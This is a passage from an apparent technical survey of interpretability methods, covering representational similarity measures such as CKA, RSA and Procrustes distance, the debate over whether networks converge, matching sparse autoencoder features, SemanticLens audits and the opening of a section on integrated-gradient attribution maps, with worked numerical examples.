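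Representational similarity analysis (RSA) never matches units at all. It measures how different each pair of inputs looks to each network, and then correlates the two lists of differences:

RSA = corr(d_X(i, j), d_Y(i, j)) over all pairs of inputs i < j

Four photographs form six pairs. In [a, b], the squared distance between two photographs is 4 if they differ in species or setting and 8 if they differ in both. In [3a, b], it is 4 for a difference in setting, 36 for a difference in species and 40 for both. The rank correlation between the two lists of squared distances is 0.87 and the ordinary correlation is 0.59, so an RSA score means little unless the researcher reports which distance measure and type of correlation they used.

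Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For [a, b] and [3a, b], YᵀX has the entries 12 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 144 + 16 = 160. The denominator is √32 × √1,312, or about 204.9, which gives a CKA of 0.78. Rotating a layer or rescaling it as a whole doesn't change CKA, but stretching a single unit does. Kang and colleagues point out that RSA with an extra centring step is equivalent to CKA.

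Procrustes distance is how far apart the layers remain after the best possible rotation. The researcher scales both tables so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, adds columns of zeros if one layer has fewer units, and calculates

d² = min ‖X − YQ‖² = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖\*

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q, and ‖·‖\* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. For [a, b] and [3a, b], d² is 0.21.

The last column of the table compares [3a, b] with a layer that has lost the indoor–outdoor unit:

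| Measure | Unchanged by | [a, b] and [3a, b] | [a, b] and its rotation | [3a, b] and [3a] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RSA (rank correlation) | Rotation, overall scale | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, overall scale | 0.78 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes d² (0 means identical) | Rotation, overall scale | 0.21 | 0 | 0.10 |

CCA is suited to testing whether a linear readout could extract the same information from both layers, provided there are many more inputs than units. CKA is better for testing whether the strongest patterns of variation agree. Procrustes distance gives more weight to the weaker patterns than CKA does, which is useful if the next layer might rely on them.

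RSA suits systems whose units have nothing in common. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, used it to compare 37 vision and language models with brain scans of eight people looking at natural scenes. The language models, which received captions instead of the images, had RSA scores near zero or negative in early visual areas, but they scored higher than the vision models in a lateral brain region that responds to bodies and movement.

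None of the measures is suitable for testing whether individual units match. The rotated layer scores perfectly on all four, but none of its units has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit of [a, b].

### Testing the measures

A similarity measure can be tested on a case with a known answer. Two networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, should develop similar layers in the same order. For each layer of one network, a good measure should give the highest score to the corresponding layer of the other. Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA for neural networks in 2019, and *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) credits them with showing that it is often better at identifying correspondences. But a measure can pass this test and still be a poor guide to how much a difference between two layers matters.

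Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, therefore used rank correlation to test whether networks that differed more in behaviour also had more dissimilar representations according to each measure. The differences included the effects of deleting important directions in a layer, the effects of random starting weights, and accuracy on data unlike the training data. CKA and CCA often correlated poorly with these differences.

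*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, reports that Procrustes distance generally tracked behaviour better in these tests than CKA or a weighted version of CCA. When researchers removed principal components from a layer, CKA still indicated high similarity after the network's accuracy had fallen by more than 15 percent. The last column of the table shows how this can happen. In [3a, b], the species unit has nine times the variance of the setting unit. CKA squares the variances, so species counts 81 times as much. Losing the setting entirely therefore lowers the score by less than 0.01, even though a network that has to tell indoors from outdoors could then only guess.

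Later tests have had mixed results. The survey describes one study in which CKA and Procrustes distance both tracked behaviour better than CCA measures, and another in which a newer measure called GULP did better than CKA. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) discuss an experiment in which RSA and CKA tracked behaviour better than linear regression from one network's units to the other's. They point out that many of the networks had random filters and performed badly, and predict the opposite result for networks that do their task well. Nobody seems to have tested that prediction yet.

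The choice of measure can easily change how models rank. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison of many models with brain data in which the models' RSA and CKA scores correlated at only 0.64. ReSi, a benchmark that appeared after the survey, compares many measures on the same vision, language and graph networks. Some of its tests base the right answer on how the networks were trained. For example, a measure should distinguish networks trained on randomized labels from networks trained on correct ones. Other tests compare similarity scores with differences in accuracy or output, much as Ding and colleagues did.

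### Outliers

A single unusual input can dominate CKA. Suppose the example had a fifth photograph, and two one-unit layers both had activations a on the first four photographs and 0 on the fifth. Their CKA would be 1. If the second network's activation on the fifth photograph changed to 10, CKA would fall to 0.05, even though the activations on the other four stayed the same. An unusual input can also make unrelated units appear similar. The units a and b have a CKA of 0, but if both had an activation of 10 on the fifth photograph, it would rise to 0.91.

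More data only partly reduces the effect of an extreme activation on CKA. With 1,000 ordinary photographs and activations of 1 or −1, a single activation of 100 in one of two otherwise identical layers still lowers CKA to about 0.09. Davari and colleagues pointed out this kind of sensitivity in 2022. Klabunde and colleagues also report that researchers could alter several layers to get CKA scores chosen in advance while barely changing functional similarity. A simple precaution is to recalculate the score without the most extreme inputs.

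### Different representations, same function

Two networks can compute the same function even if one has a layer with activations [a, b] and the other has [3a, b] in its place. Tripling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias triples its activation, and dividing its outgoing weights by three keeps the network's output the same. If a and b are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the linear CKA between these layers is 0.78.

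The score can fall much further. Suppose the second network has the units a and b plus N copies of c, and the outgoing weights of the copies cancel each other out. The copies have no effect on the output, but they do enter the formula:

CKA = √2 / √(2 + N²)

The CKA is 0.82 for one copy (with an outgoing weight of zero), 0.14 for ten and 0.014 for a hundred. Yamins and Nayebi prove that raw CKA can tend to zero in this way for networks that compute the same function. They propose removing the redundant part before comparing the networks, for instance by counting each distinct unit once. They also prove that a CKA very close to 1 guarantees a good Procrustes fit, so in this respect high scores are safer to interpret than low ones.

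Whether ordinary training produces such differences depends on the training procedure. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes a random walk through the weights of a two-layer linear network that keeps changing the hidden representation without changing the output. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of linear autoencoders and counted how many pairs had a CKA of at least 0.99. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs reached this threshold at any finite training set size. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pairs reached it reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples. Results for image networks were less consistent and several of their predictions failed, but weight decay again removed the extra differences in distances between inputs.

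### Too few inputs or too few neurons

Even unrelated layers have a CKA above zero. To find the chance level, a researcher can shuffle the inputs of one network, so that its activations on the dog go with the other network's activations on some other photograph. Shi and colleagues give the exact average over all shuffles:

chance CKA = √(PR_X · PR_Y) / (n − 1)

The participation ratio (PR) is roughly the number of directions in which a layer varies. It equals (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the layer's principal directions. PR is 2 for [a, b] and 1.22 for [3a, b], so the chance level with four photographs is 0.52. The score of 0.78 looks much less impressive next to that, and a third of all possible shuffles score at least as high.

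The chance level of CKA rises with the width of the layers. For two layers of d independent noise units each, compared on n inputs, it is about d/(n + d), or about 0.89 when each layer has eight times as many units as there are inputs. Units in real networks vary together, which lowers the participation ratio and the chance level, but the chance level is still higher for wide layers. A debiased version of CKA has a chance level of zero.

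Recording only some of the neurons biases the score downward. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance. The CKA between the whole layer and N of its own units is √(N/100), so a sample of 25 units scores only 0.5 against the layer it came from. Kang and colleagues analyzed the effect in realistic layers, where a few directions are much stronger than the rest. With few neurons, the principal directions of the sample differ more from those of the full population, and both CCA and CKA fall. To correct for this, they assume that the strengths of the directions follow a power law, estimate that law from the sample, and infer the overlap between the full populations. The correction can recover only the leading directions. The bias matters most for brain recordings, since a researcher can record every unit of an artificial network.

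Irrelevant noise has a similar effect. According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), adding strong noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can lower CKA to about √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions in the shared signal and n is the number of inputs. With ten dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.1.

### Are networks converging?

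In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. They gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models. Their main measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is the share of an item's ten most similar items that two models have in common. Better language models had higher overlap with the vision models.

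In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out that larger models get higher scores for two reasons unrelated to convergence. Their layers are wider, which raises the chance level of CKA. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the highest score will be larger by chance alone.

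Gröger and colleagues corrected for both. They shuffled the inputs many times, each time using the same shuffle for every layer and taking the maximum over layer pairs again. Let t be the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max((s − t)/(1 − t), 0)

so it is 0 for anything within the range of chance and 1 for a perfect match. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and for Procrustes distance it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

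Shi and colleagues found a weakness in the calibration. The highest CKA and the highest chance level can come from different pairs of layers. Suppose a small model's best pair scores 0.30 and the highest chance level among its pairs is 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.22. In a larger model the best pair scores 0.40, but some other pair, with much wider layers, has a chance level of 0.35. The calibrated score drops to 0.08, even if the chance level for the best pair hasn't changed. To see how much this matters, Shi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between CKA and size in four families of language models, averaged over 17 vision models:

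| Family | Raw maximum | Calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families when the comparison used layers at a fixed depth instead of taking a maximum. Calibration changed the trend of debiased CKA by at most 0.06. Global convergence therefore remains an open question, and the data are thin, since LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each. A trend is also weak support for any hypothesis about convergence if its sign changes with a routine preprocessing choice, as it did for BLOOMZ at middle depth. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before normalizing them, and with this step the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. With normalization alone, they were −1.00 and −0.92.

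*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) questioned the split between local and global structure. It built a minimum spanning tree for each model, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also grew with model size after calibration, which the paper took as evidence of global convergence. But a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the shared ones, so the trees add little to the neighbour results.

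A more informative part of the study by You and colleagues compared distances by giving each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. At a setting where a 10% difference in length cuts a link's weight to 0.39, the average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. At a setting ten times stricter, both were below 6%. Some drop is inevitable, but the growth with model size also flattened. Models seem to agree much more on which inputs belong together than on how far apart they are.

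### Larger collections of images

With only 1,024 images, even the nearest neighbours may not be very similar. A photograph of a red sports car might have a bus among its ten nearest neighbours because the collection has few cars. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million images. The overlap between a vision model, DINOv2, and a language model, OpenLLaMA, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still thousands of times the chance level, but the two models share less than one neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62, so a much higher overlap is possible with a collection this large.

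The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, at 1% of its size. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original experiment tested broad categories. Shi and colleagues agree that the fall in overlap comes at least partly from this change of scale. The relationship between overlap and ability also weakened in newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models. On four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the line fitted to the original models predicted the newer models' overlap worse than guessing their average overlap.

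The next experiment used ImageNet photographs with captions of up to 500 words. Agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between pairs of vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA. CKA mostly reflects a few strong directions, while RSA depends on the order of all the distances, so this again suggests that vision and language models agree on broad categories but disagree on details.

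Some of the disagreement could come from the captions. One caption is only one of many ways to describe a scene. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) separates the two effects by writing the raw score as

CKA = CKA\* · A_image · A_text

where CKA\* is the similarity between the models' average representations of each scene, and the two factors measure how reliably one image or one caption represents it. If CKA\* is 0.8 and the factors are 0.9 and 0.5, the raw score is only 0.36. Averaging over several captions raises A_text towards 1. Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions narrowed the gap only up to 100–250 words, which suggests that missing detail isn't the whole explanation. But one long caption is not the same as an average of many, so their result doesn't rule out unreliable captions as part of the cause.

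### Shared features and their use

A high score can come from a few shared directions. In the ImageNet experiment, three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. If those directions separate animals from vehicles and indoor from outdoor scenes, two networks can score highly without both having anything like a dog-face feature. A researcher could check this by repeating the comparison on photographs of dogs alone. Koepke and colleagues did something similar when they calculated RSA separately within each ImageNet class. Scores between vision and language models were 77–85% of those between pairs of vision models.

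The score also doesn't show whether either network uses the information they share. Suppose two networks have the same layer [a, b], but one classifies the animal using only a, while the other classifies the setting using only b. Every measure in this section gives a perfect score, although the two networks use none of the same information. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves more generally that two tasks can have identical representations, and therefore a CKA of 1, while the Fisher alignment of their output weights is zero, which means roughly that the tasks depend on those weights in entirely different ways. No formula based on CKA alone can distinguish this case from one in which the tasks use the weights identically. To find out whether a network uses the indoor–outdoor unit, a researcher has to change that unit's activation and measure the effect on the output.

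## Matching individual features between networks

To find the dog-face unit's counterpart in a second network, a researcher has to compare it with every candidate there and decide how close a match must be.

### Correlating units one to one

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks based on AlexNet from different random starting weights. They ran ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs through the networks and correlated every channel in a layer of one network with every channel in the same layer of another.

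They then paired the channels in two ways. The first picks the best partner for each channel separately, so several channels can share a partner. The second, one-to-one matching, gives every channel its own partner and maximizes the total correlation. If one network has six channels for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

With a match threshold of 0.5, 17% of the channels in the first layer had no match, compared with 92% in the fourth layer and 75% in the fifth.

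A channel without a match may still carry information that the other network has. In the earlier rotation example, the two layers carry the same information, but a threshold of 0.5 would match every unit and 0.8 would match none. Li and colleagues therefore also tried to predict each channel from a weighted sum of a few channels in the other network. This worked in the first two layers, with an average of 4.7 channels per prediction in the first and 2.5 in the second. In later layers the predictions were poor even with no limit on the number of channels, and the researchers didn't fully understand why.

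### The best match by luck

A search through thousands of candidates always returns a best match, so that match should be compared with the best one from an equally large search among unrelated units. For two unrelated units with roughly normal activations, the correlation over n photographs varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The highest correlation among 10,000 unrelated candidates will be nearly four standard deviations above zero, which is about 0.38 with 100 photographs and 0.04 with 10,000. Li and colleagues had 50,000 photographs and at most a few hundred candidates per layer, so the best match by chance would have a correlation of only about 0.01.

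Chance correlations can be higher when features are rarely active. Suppose each feature is active on just 5 of 10,000 photographs, always at the same strength. Two features that are both active on one photograph have a correlation of 0.2, and a given feature will overlap this way with about 25 of 10,000 unrelated candidates. The highest chance correlation is then five times what the normal approximation predicts.

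Measuring the effect of chance is safer than assuming a formula for it. Researchers can measure it by shuffling the photographs and repeating the whole search, as Gröger and colleagues did when they compared layers. An untrained network is a useful second control, because two units may both respond to contrast before any training. Neither control helps with features that appear together in the photographs, such as fur and dogs' bodies.

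### Matching sparse autoencoder features

If two sparse autoencoders are trained on the same layer of the same network, a researcher can match their features by comparing their directions, without using any photographs. Each feature has an encoder vector, which the autoencoder uses to compute the feature's value from the layer's activations, and a decoder vector, which it uses to reconstruct those activations.

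Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched features between the two autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features were shared in the language model Pythia 160M, and 30% in the much larger Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders also had four times as many features.

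In a layer with 768 neurons, the best match for a feature among 16,000 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14. Chance is therefore not the main concern when two features have a similarity of 0.7, even though that allows an angle of about 46 degrees between them.

A bigger danger is that all the vectors may share an offset. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) measured the average similarity between cluster centres of a layer's activations. It was 0.36 in Pythia and 0.30 in the image model DINOv2, and fell to about zero once they subtracted the mean activation. If all the vectors in a dictionary shared a part that contributed 0.36 to each similarity, two features would reach 0.7 when their distinctive parts had a similarity of only (0.7 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.53. Random vectors are therefore a fair null only if they have the same mean as the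 real dictionary.

### How much a dictionary changes between runs

The results of Paulo and Belrose are a problem for anyone comparing networks, because the two autoencoders were applied to the same network. A feature missing from the second autoencoder's dictionary may still be in the network. Many of the unmatched features also looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 on the detection test, but the feature's similarity to its assigned partner in the other run was only 0.10.

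Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. They required a similarity of 0.7 between decoder vectors only. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The shares depended on the type of autoencoder:

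| Type | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

TopK keeps only a fixed number of the highest feature values, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. The ReLU version was the most stable but reconstructed the activations least accurately. Training a TopK autoencoder for longer improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

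The 75% and the 42% are not directly comparable, since Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule, a larger dictionary and a different model.

Unstable features mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. They were active less than half as often as stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, but removing the stable ones still did far more damage. The unstable features were more than noise, because as a group they occupied nearly the same part of the activation space in every run, although their individual directions differed. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, since different runs recovered the same plane with different axes, as with the rotated layer.

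Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable features. Measuring stability therefore detects a failure that Heap and colleagues had shown explanation scores can miss.

Stability can also be an artefact of the training set-up. Archetypal autoencoders, which build each feature from a fixed set of cluster centres, had seemed unusually stable, but Brzozowski and Chung point out that the runs all began with identical decoder vectors. On DINOv2, the average distance between matched features was 0.433 for ordinary autoencoders with random starts, 0.243 for archetypal ones, and 0.068 for ordinary ones that started from the same cluster centres. The DINOv2 test used only photographs of rabbits, but it shows that a shared start can produce this stability. In a separate test on Pythia with random starts, the archetypal runs converged more slowly than the ordinary ones. In *Aligned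 Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung instead tie each encoder vector to its decoder vector, and report better agreement between runs.

Before comparing two networks, a researcher should train several autoencoders on each one and match features between autoencoders trained on the same network, using the same rule as for the comparison between networks. If 75% of features have a match within a network and 60% have a match in the other network, the researcher should judge the 60% against 75%, not 100%.

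### One dictionary for several networks

Directions in two networks can't be compared directly, because the layers have different neurons. One solution is to match features by their activations on the same photographs. Another is to train a single dictionary on both networks.

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary of 6,144 features on DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer. Each network has its own encoder and decoder. Each training step picks one network at random, computes feature values from its activations, and uses those values to rebuild the activations of all three. Feature 500 in one network corresponds to feature 500 in the others by construction, so the researcher has to test whether the correspondence is real.

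One measure, firing entropy, is 1 when a feature is active equally often in all three networks. More than 1,000 features scored 1. But a feature active on 100 image patches in each network would score 1 even if the patches were all different. The co-firing proportion is a better test of a match because it measures the share of a feature's activations in one network that occur on patches where it is also active in the other two. It averaged 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.33 for the supervised transformer and 0.34 for SigLIP. If a feature were active on a random 1% of patches in each network, the proportion would be 0.0001, so the overlap is far greater than chance would produce.

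Joint training rewards agreement, however, so the researchers also compared the joint dictionary with autoencoders trained on each network alone. Between 23% and 38% of features had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.5, compared with 0% for random vectors with the same mean and variance as the separate dictionaries. They interpreted the low overlap as a sign that joint training finds features that separate training may miss. That is possible, but two autoencoders trained separately on the same network also learn some different features, and the overlap between those would be the right comparison.

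Features that were active together more often also contributed more to rebuilding the activations (a correlation of 0.63). Some of this correlation is automatic, because both measures rise when a feature is active more often.

### Predicting one network's concepts from another

Matching features in pairs fails if one network has a single feature for dogs' ears and snouts and the other has a separate feature for each. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, avoid this by predicting each concept from the other network's whole layer. Their method, RSVC, works on one class at a time:

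1. Collect photographs that either network assigns to the class, and cut each into 16 patches.
2. Split the first network's activations A₁ into ten concepts, A₁ ≈ U₁W₁. Each row of W₁ is a direction, and each column of U₁ gives one concept's strength in every patch.
3. Predict each column of U₁ from the second network's activations A₂, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero.
4. On new photographs, correlate the predicted strengths with the true ones.
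5. Repeat in the other direction, since the first network may contain the second's concepts without the reverse being true.

Testing on the new photographs is essential because a layer with 2,000 units can fit almost any pattern across 80 patches, so a good fit on the training patches would not be evidence of a match.

RSVC has no fixed threshold for a match. Kondapaneni and colleagues compare each score with how well the first network's own activations predict the same concept, which gives a rough ceiling. A score of 0.60 is nearly perfect if the ceiling is 0.65 and poor if it is 0.95. A researcher can find the chance level by shuffling the concept strengths across photographs before fitting.

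One test of RSVC used two networks with a known difference, both trained on bird photographs with added pink squares. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of photographs of one duck, the common eider, and on no other species. For the second, it appeared on half of all photographs, so it didn't help identify the species. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first network, and the second network's activations predicted it with a correlation of about zero. Two other eider concepts, for plumage and water, still had high scores. RSVC can therefore detect that a network lacks a concept without lowering the scores of the other concepts, at least when the missing concept is this simple.

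They then compared four pairs of ordinary networks. Most concepts scored above 0.6, but in three of the pairs, some concepts important to one network scored low when predicted from the other. For example, ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. A small vision transformer's predictions for it were too high for weight plates and too low for people, which suggests that the transformer didn't represent the combination. The transformer also had a concept for mixed fruit including strawberries that ResNet-50 couldn't reproduce.

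A low correlation could come from patches that don't affect the network's decisions. To check this, Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced one concept's true strengths with the predicted ones and ran the result through the rest of the first network. Worse predictions changed the output more for important concepts but hardly changed it for unimportant ones.

They also fine-tuned the pretrained models DINO and MAE on bird photographs. Two versions of DINO fine-tuned with different random seeds had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.80 between DINO and MAE. The two versions shared the same pretraining, so 0.89 probably overstates the agreement between two fully independent training runs. Increasing the number of concepts from 10 to 20 per class added a disproportionate number of dissimilar ones, so a count of "unique" concepts means little without the number of concepts per class.

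### Following features through training

The same tools can compare a network with earlier versions of itself. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the data). They trained sparse autoencoders on its 12 layers at many points during training, using the token that gathers information about the whole image.

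For each feature, they calculated two scores at each of the other layers and epochs. For the first, they applied the original autoencoder to the new activations and correlated the feature's new values with its original ones. For the second, they trained a new autoencoder on those activations and took the original feature's highest correlation with any of the new features. They kept the higher score, because the first method fails if the feature's direction has changed and the second fails if the new autoencoder didn't learn the feature.

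Features moved mostly towards earlier layers, and mainly in the first part of training. In the regions with the most movement, features shifted by about 2.5 layers on average. At most 4% of features from any starting point moved deeper. Features in the deeper layers settled sooner. In a sample of features from several epochs, the share that responded mainly to one class rose from 8% at epoch 1 to 33% at epoch 300.

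If a dog-face feature moved from layer 8 to layer 6 while a wheel feature stayed in layer 8, a CKA score between two layers could show that the layers had become more or less alike, but not which feature had moved, because it would combine both facts in one number.

The details are less certain. Järve and colleagues counted a feature as present wherever its score was more than half of its highest score elsewhere. A feature whose best score was 0.10 would count as present at 0.06, so random variation could look like movement. Some features may also seem to disappear only because a new autoencoder split the activations differently. The researchers used one training run per dataset and left tests with several seeds to future work.

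### Comparing what features mean

All the methods so far compare directions or activations. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, instead compare what the top-activating images show. For each unit, they take about 30 of these images, crop them to the relevant region, and run them through a separate model such as CLIP. The average ϑ of the resulting vectors v₁ to v_m represents the unit. They can then compare two units even if the units come from networks with different designs and datasets.

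They define four measures:

- **Clarity** is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of a unit's own images.
- **Similarity** between units j and k is cos(ϑⱼ, ϑₖ).
- **Redundancy** is each unit's similarity to its closest neighbour, averaged over all units.
- **Polysemanticity** splits a unit's images into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each, and takes 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two sums.

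Suppose a unit has two images of cats, both at (1, 0), and two of cars, both at (0, 1). Of the six pairs of images, two have a similarity of 1 and four have a similarity of 0, so clarity is 1/3. The two clusters have a similarity of 0, so polysemanticity is 1. The unit's average vector is (0.5, 0.5). A second unit, for cats sitting on cars, might have all its images at (0.7, 0.7). The similarity between the units is then 1, the maximum, although no image from one has a similarity above 0.71 with any image from the other. Researchers should therefore check polysemanticity before trusting a match.

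Redundancy scores also need a null comparison, because wide layers score higher partly by chance. A unit's closest match among 2,000 others will usually be closer than its closest match among 500, even if the units are unrelated.

Dreyer and colleagues compared measures of clarity, similarity and polysemanticity with more than 218 people's judgements of sets of top-activating images. The correlations were above 0.74. The participants did not have to predict a unit's response, and neither did the people who rated VITAL's images.

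The comparison can reveal differences that a single score would not. For example, one ResNet50 used the same mop-like feature for both mops and Komondors, which are dogs with a white coat like a mop. A more extensively trained ResNet50 had a separate feature for the dog.

### Two audits

Dreyer and colleagues also used the method to search for units that a network shouldn't rely on. They wrote lists of valid and spurious concepts for the class "ox", embedded the descriptions with CLIP, and compared them with the units that mattered most to a ResNet50. Some units matched curved horns, but others matched palm trees, carts and Indian people.

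They then generated images containing these things but no ox. When an image had only one, the network's score for "ox" was almost always lower than for real photographs of oxen (an AUC above 0.98). With all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the images. This is much better evidence than the match with CLIP alone, because it tests the network's behaviour.

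The other audit examined a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Units for red skin and blue plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma". The researchers removed 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer because they matched spurious concepts. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, but adding a red tint still reduced accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%. Some information about redness presumably remained in units with other labels, so a search by meaning may not find every unit that matters. Retraining with artificial plasters, rulers and red tints worked far better.

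### Blind spots of the embedding model

SemanticLens can only distinguish features that the embedding model distinguishes. If CLIP places birds with white tails and birds with dark tails at nearly the same point, a unit that responds to white tails and one that responds to dark tails will appear to be the same. Clarity can mislead in the same way, since images that CLIP can't distinguish look perfectly consistent. This worry is realistic because CLIP scores barely changed in experiments by Gu and colleagues when the evidence behind the descriptions changed.

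Dreyer and colleagues found that some embedding models agreed with human judgments of similarity better than others, and that newer versions of CLIP generally did better. For the melanoma audit, they switched to a version trained on skin lesions. A researcher can repeat the comparison with a second embedding model, preferably one trained without captions, and treat any match that disappears as doubtful. They can also include pairs of images that differ only in the detail of interest, to check that the embeddings reflect that detail.

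### Checking images against activations

Two features can look alike and still respond to different inputs. Kondapaneni and colleagues warn that a concept and its prediction from another network may share top images but be uncorrelated on all the others. Their regression makes this more likely, because squared error penalizes mistakes on the largest values most. They therefore show the patches where the prediction is much too high or much too low, which is how they noticed the weight plates in the barbell example. Features with similar meanings can also have different functions. Dreyer and colleagues note that the stripes of a zebra and of a striped boarfish look alike, but a network that must tell the animals apart may use them very differently.

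Features that activate on the same parts of photographs can also have different visualizations. Thasarathan and colleagues used MACO to synthesize images for the same joint features in each of their three networks. One feature was active on brown grass in photographs, but some of the networks' synthesized images also contained birds. Another feature, for curves, produced much larger curves for DINOv2 than for the other two. Activations on ordinary photographs could easily miss such differences, since a joint feature often fires on the same patches in all three networks. The synthesized images don't prove that the networks differ, because the birds may be an artifact of MACO. Testing the networks on photographs of birds without grass, and of grass without birds, would show whether they do.

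## Explaining single predictions with attribution maps

Attribution maps are meant to explain why a network made a particular prediction, such as labelling one photograph "terrier". A researcher may not know this even after learning what the dog-face unit responds to. There are many ways to compute attribution maps, and they can give very different maps of the same prediction.

### Gradients and baselines

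The oldest method takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Feature visualization uses the same kind of gradient to change an image, but here the image stays fixed and the gradient itself is the map. It shows where a tiny change would affect the score most, which can differ from what produced the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input:

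f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the input gets no credit, although only the input could have raised the output. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, also gives 0 unless the noise pushes some copies below 1.

Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

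IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

From a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is ½ × 2 = 1. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's output at the input x and at the baseline x′. This property is called completeness.

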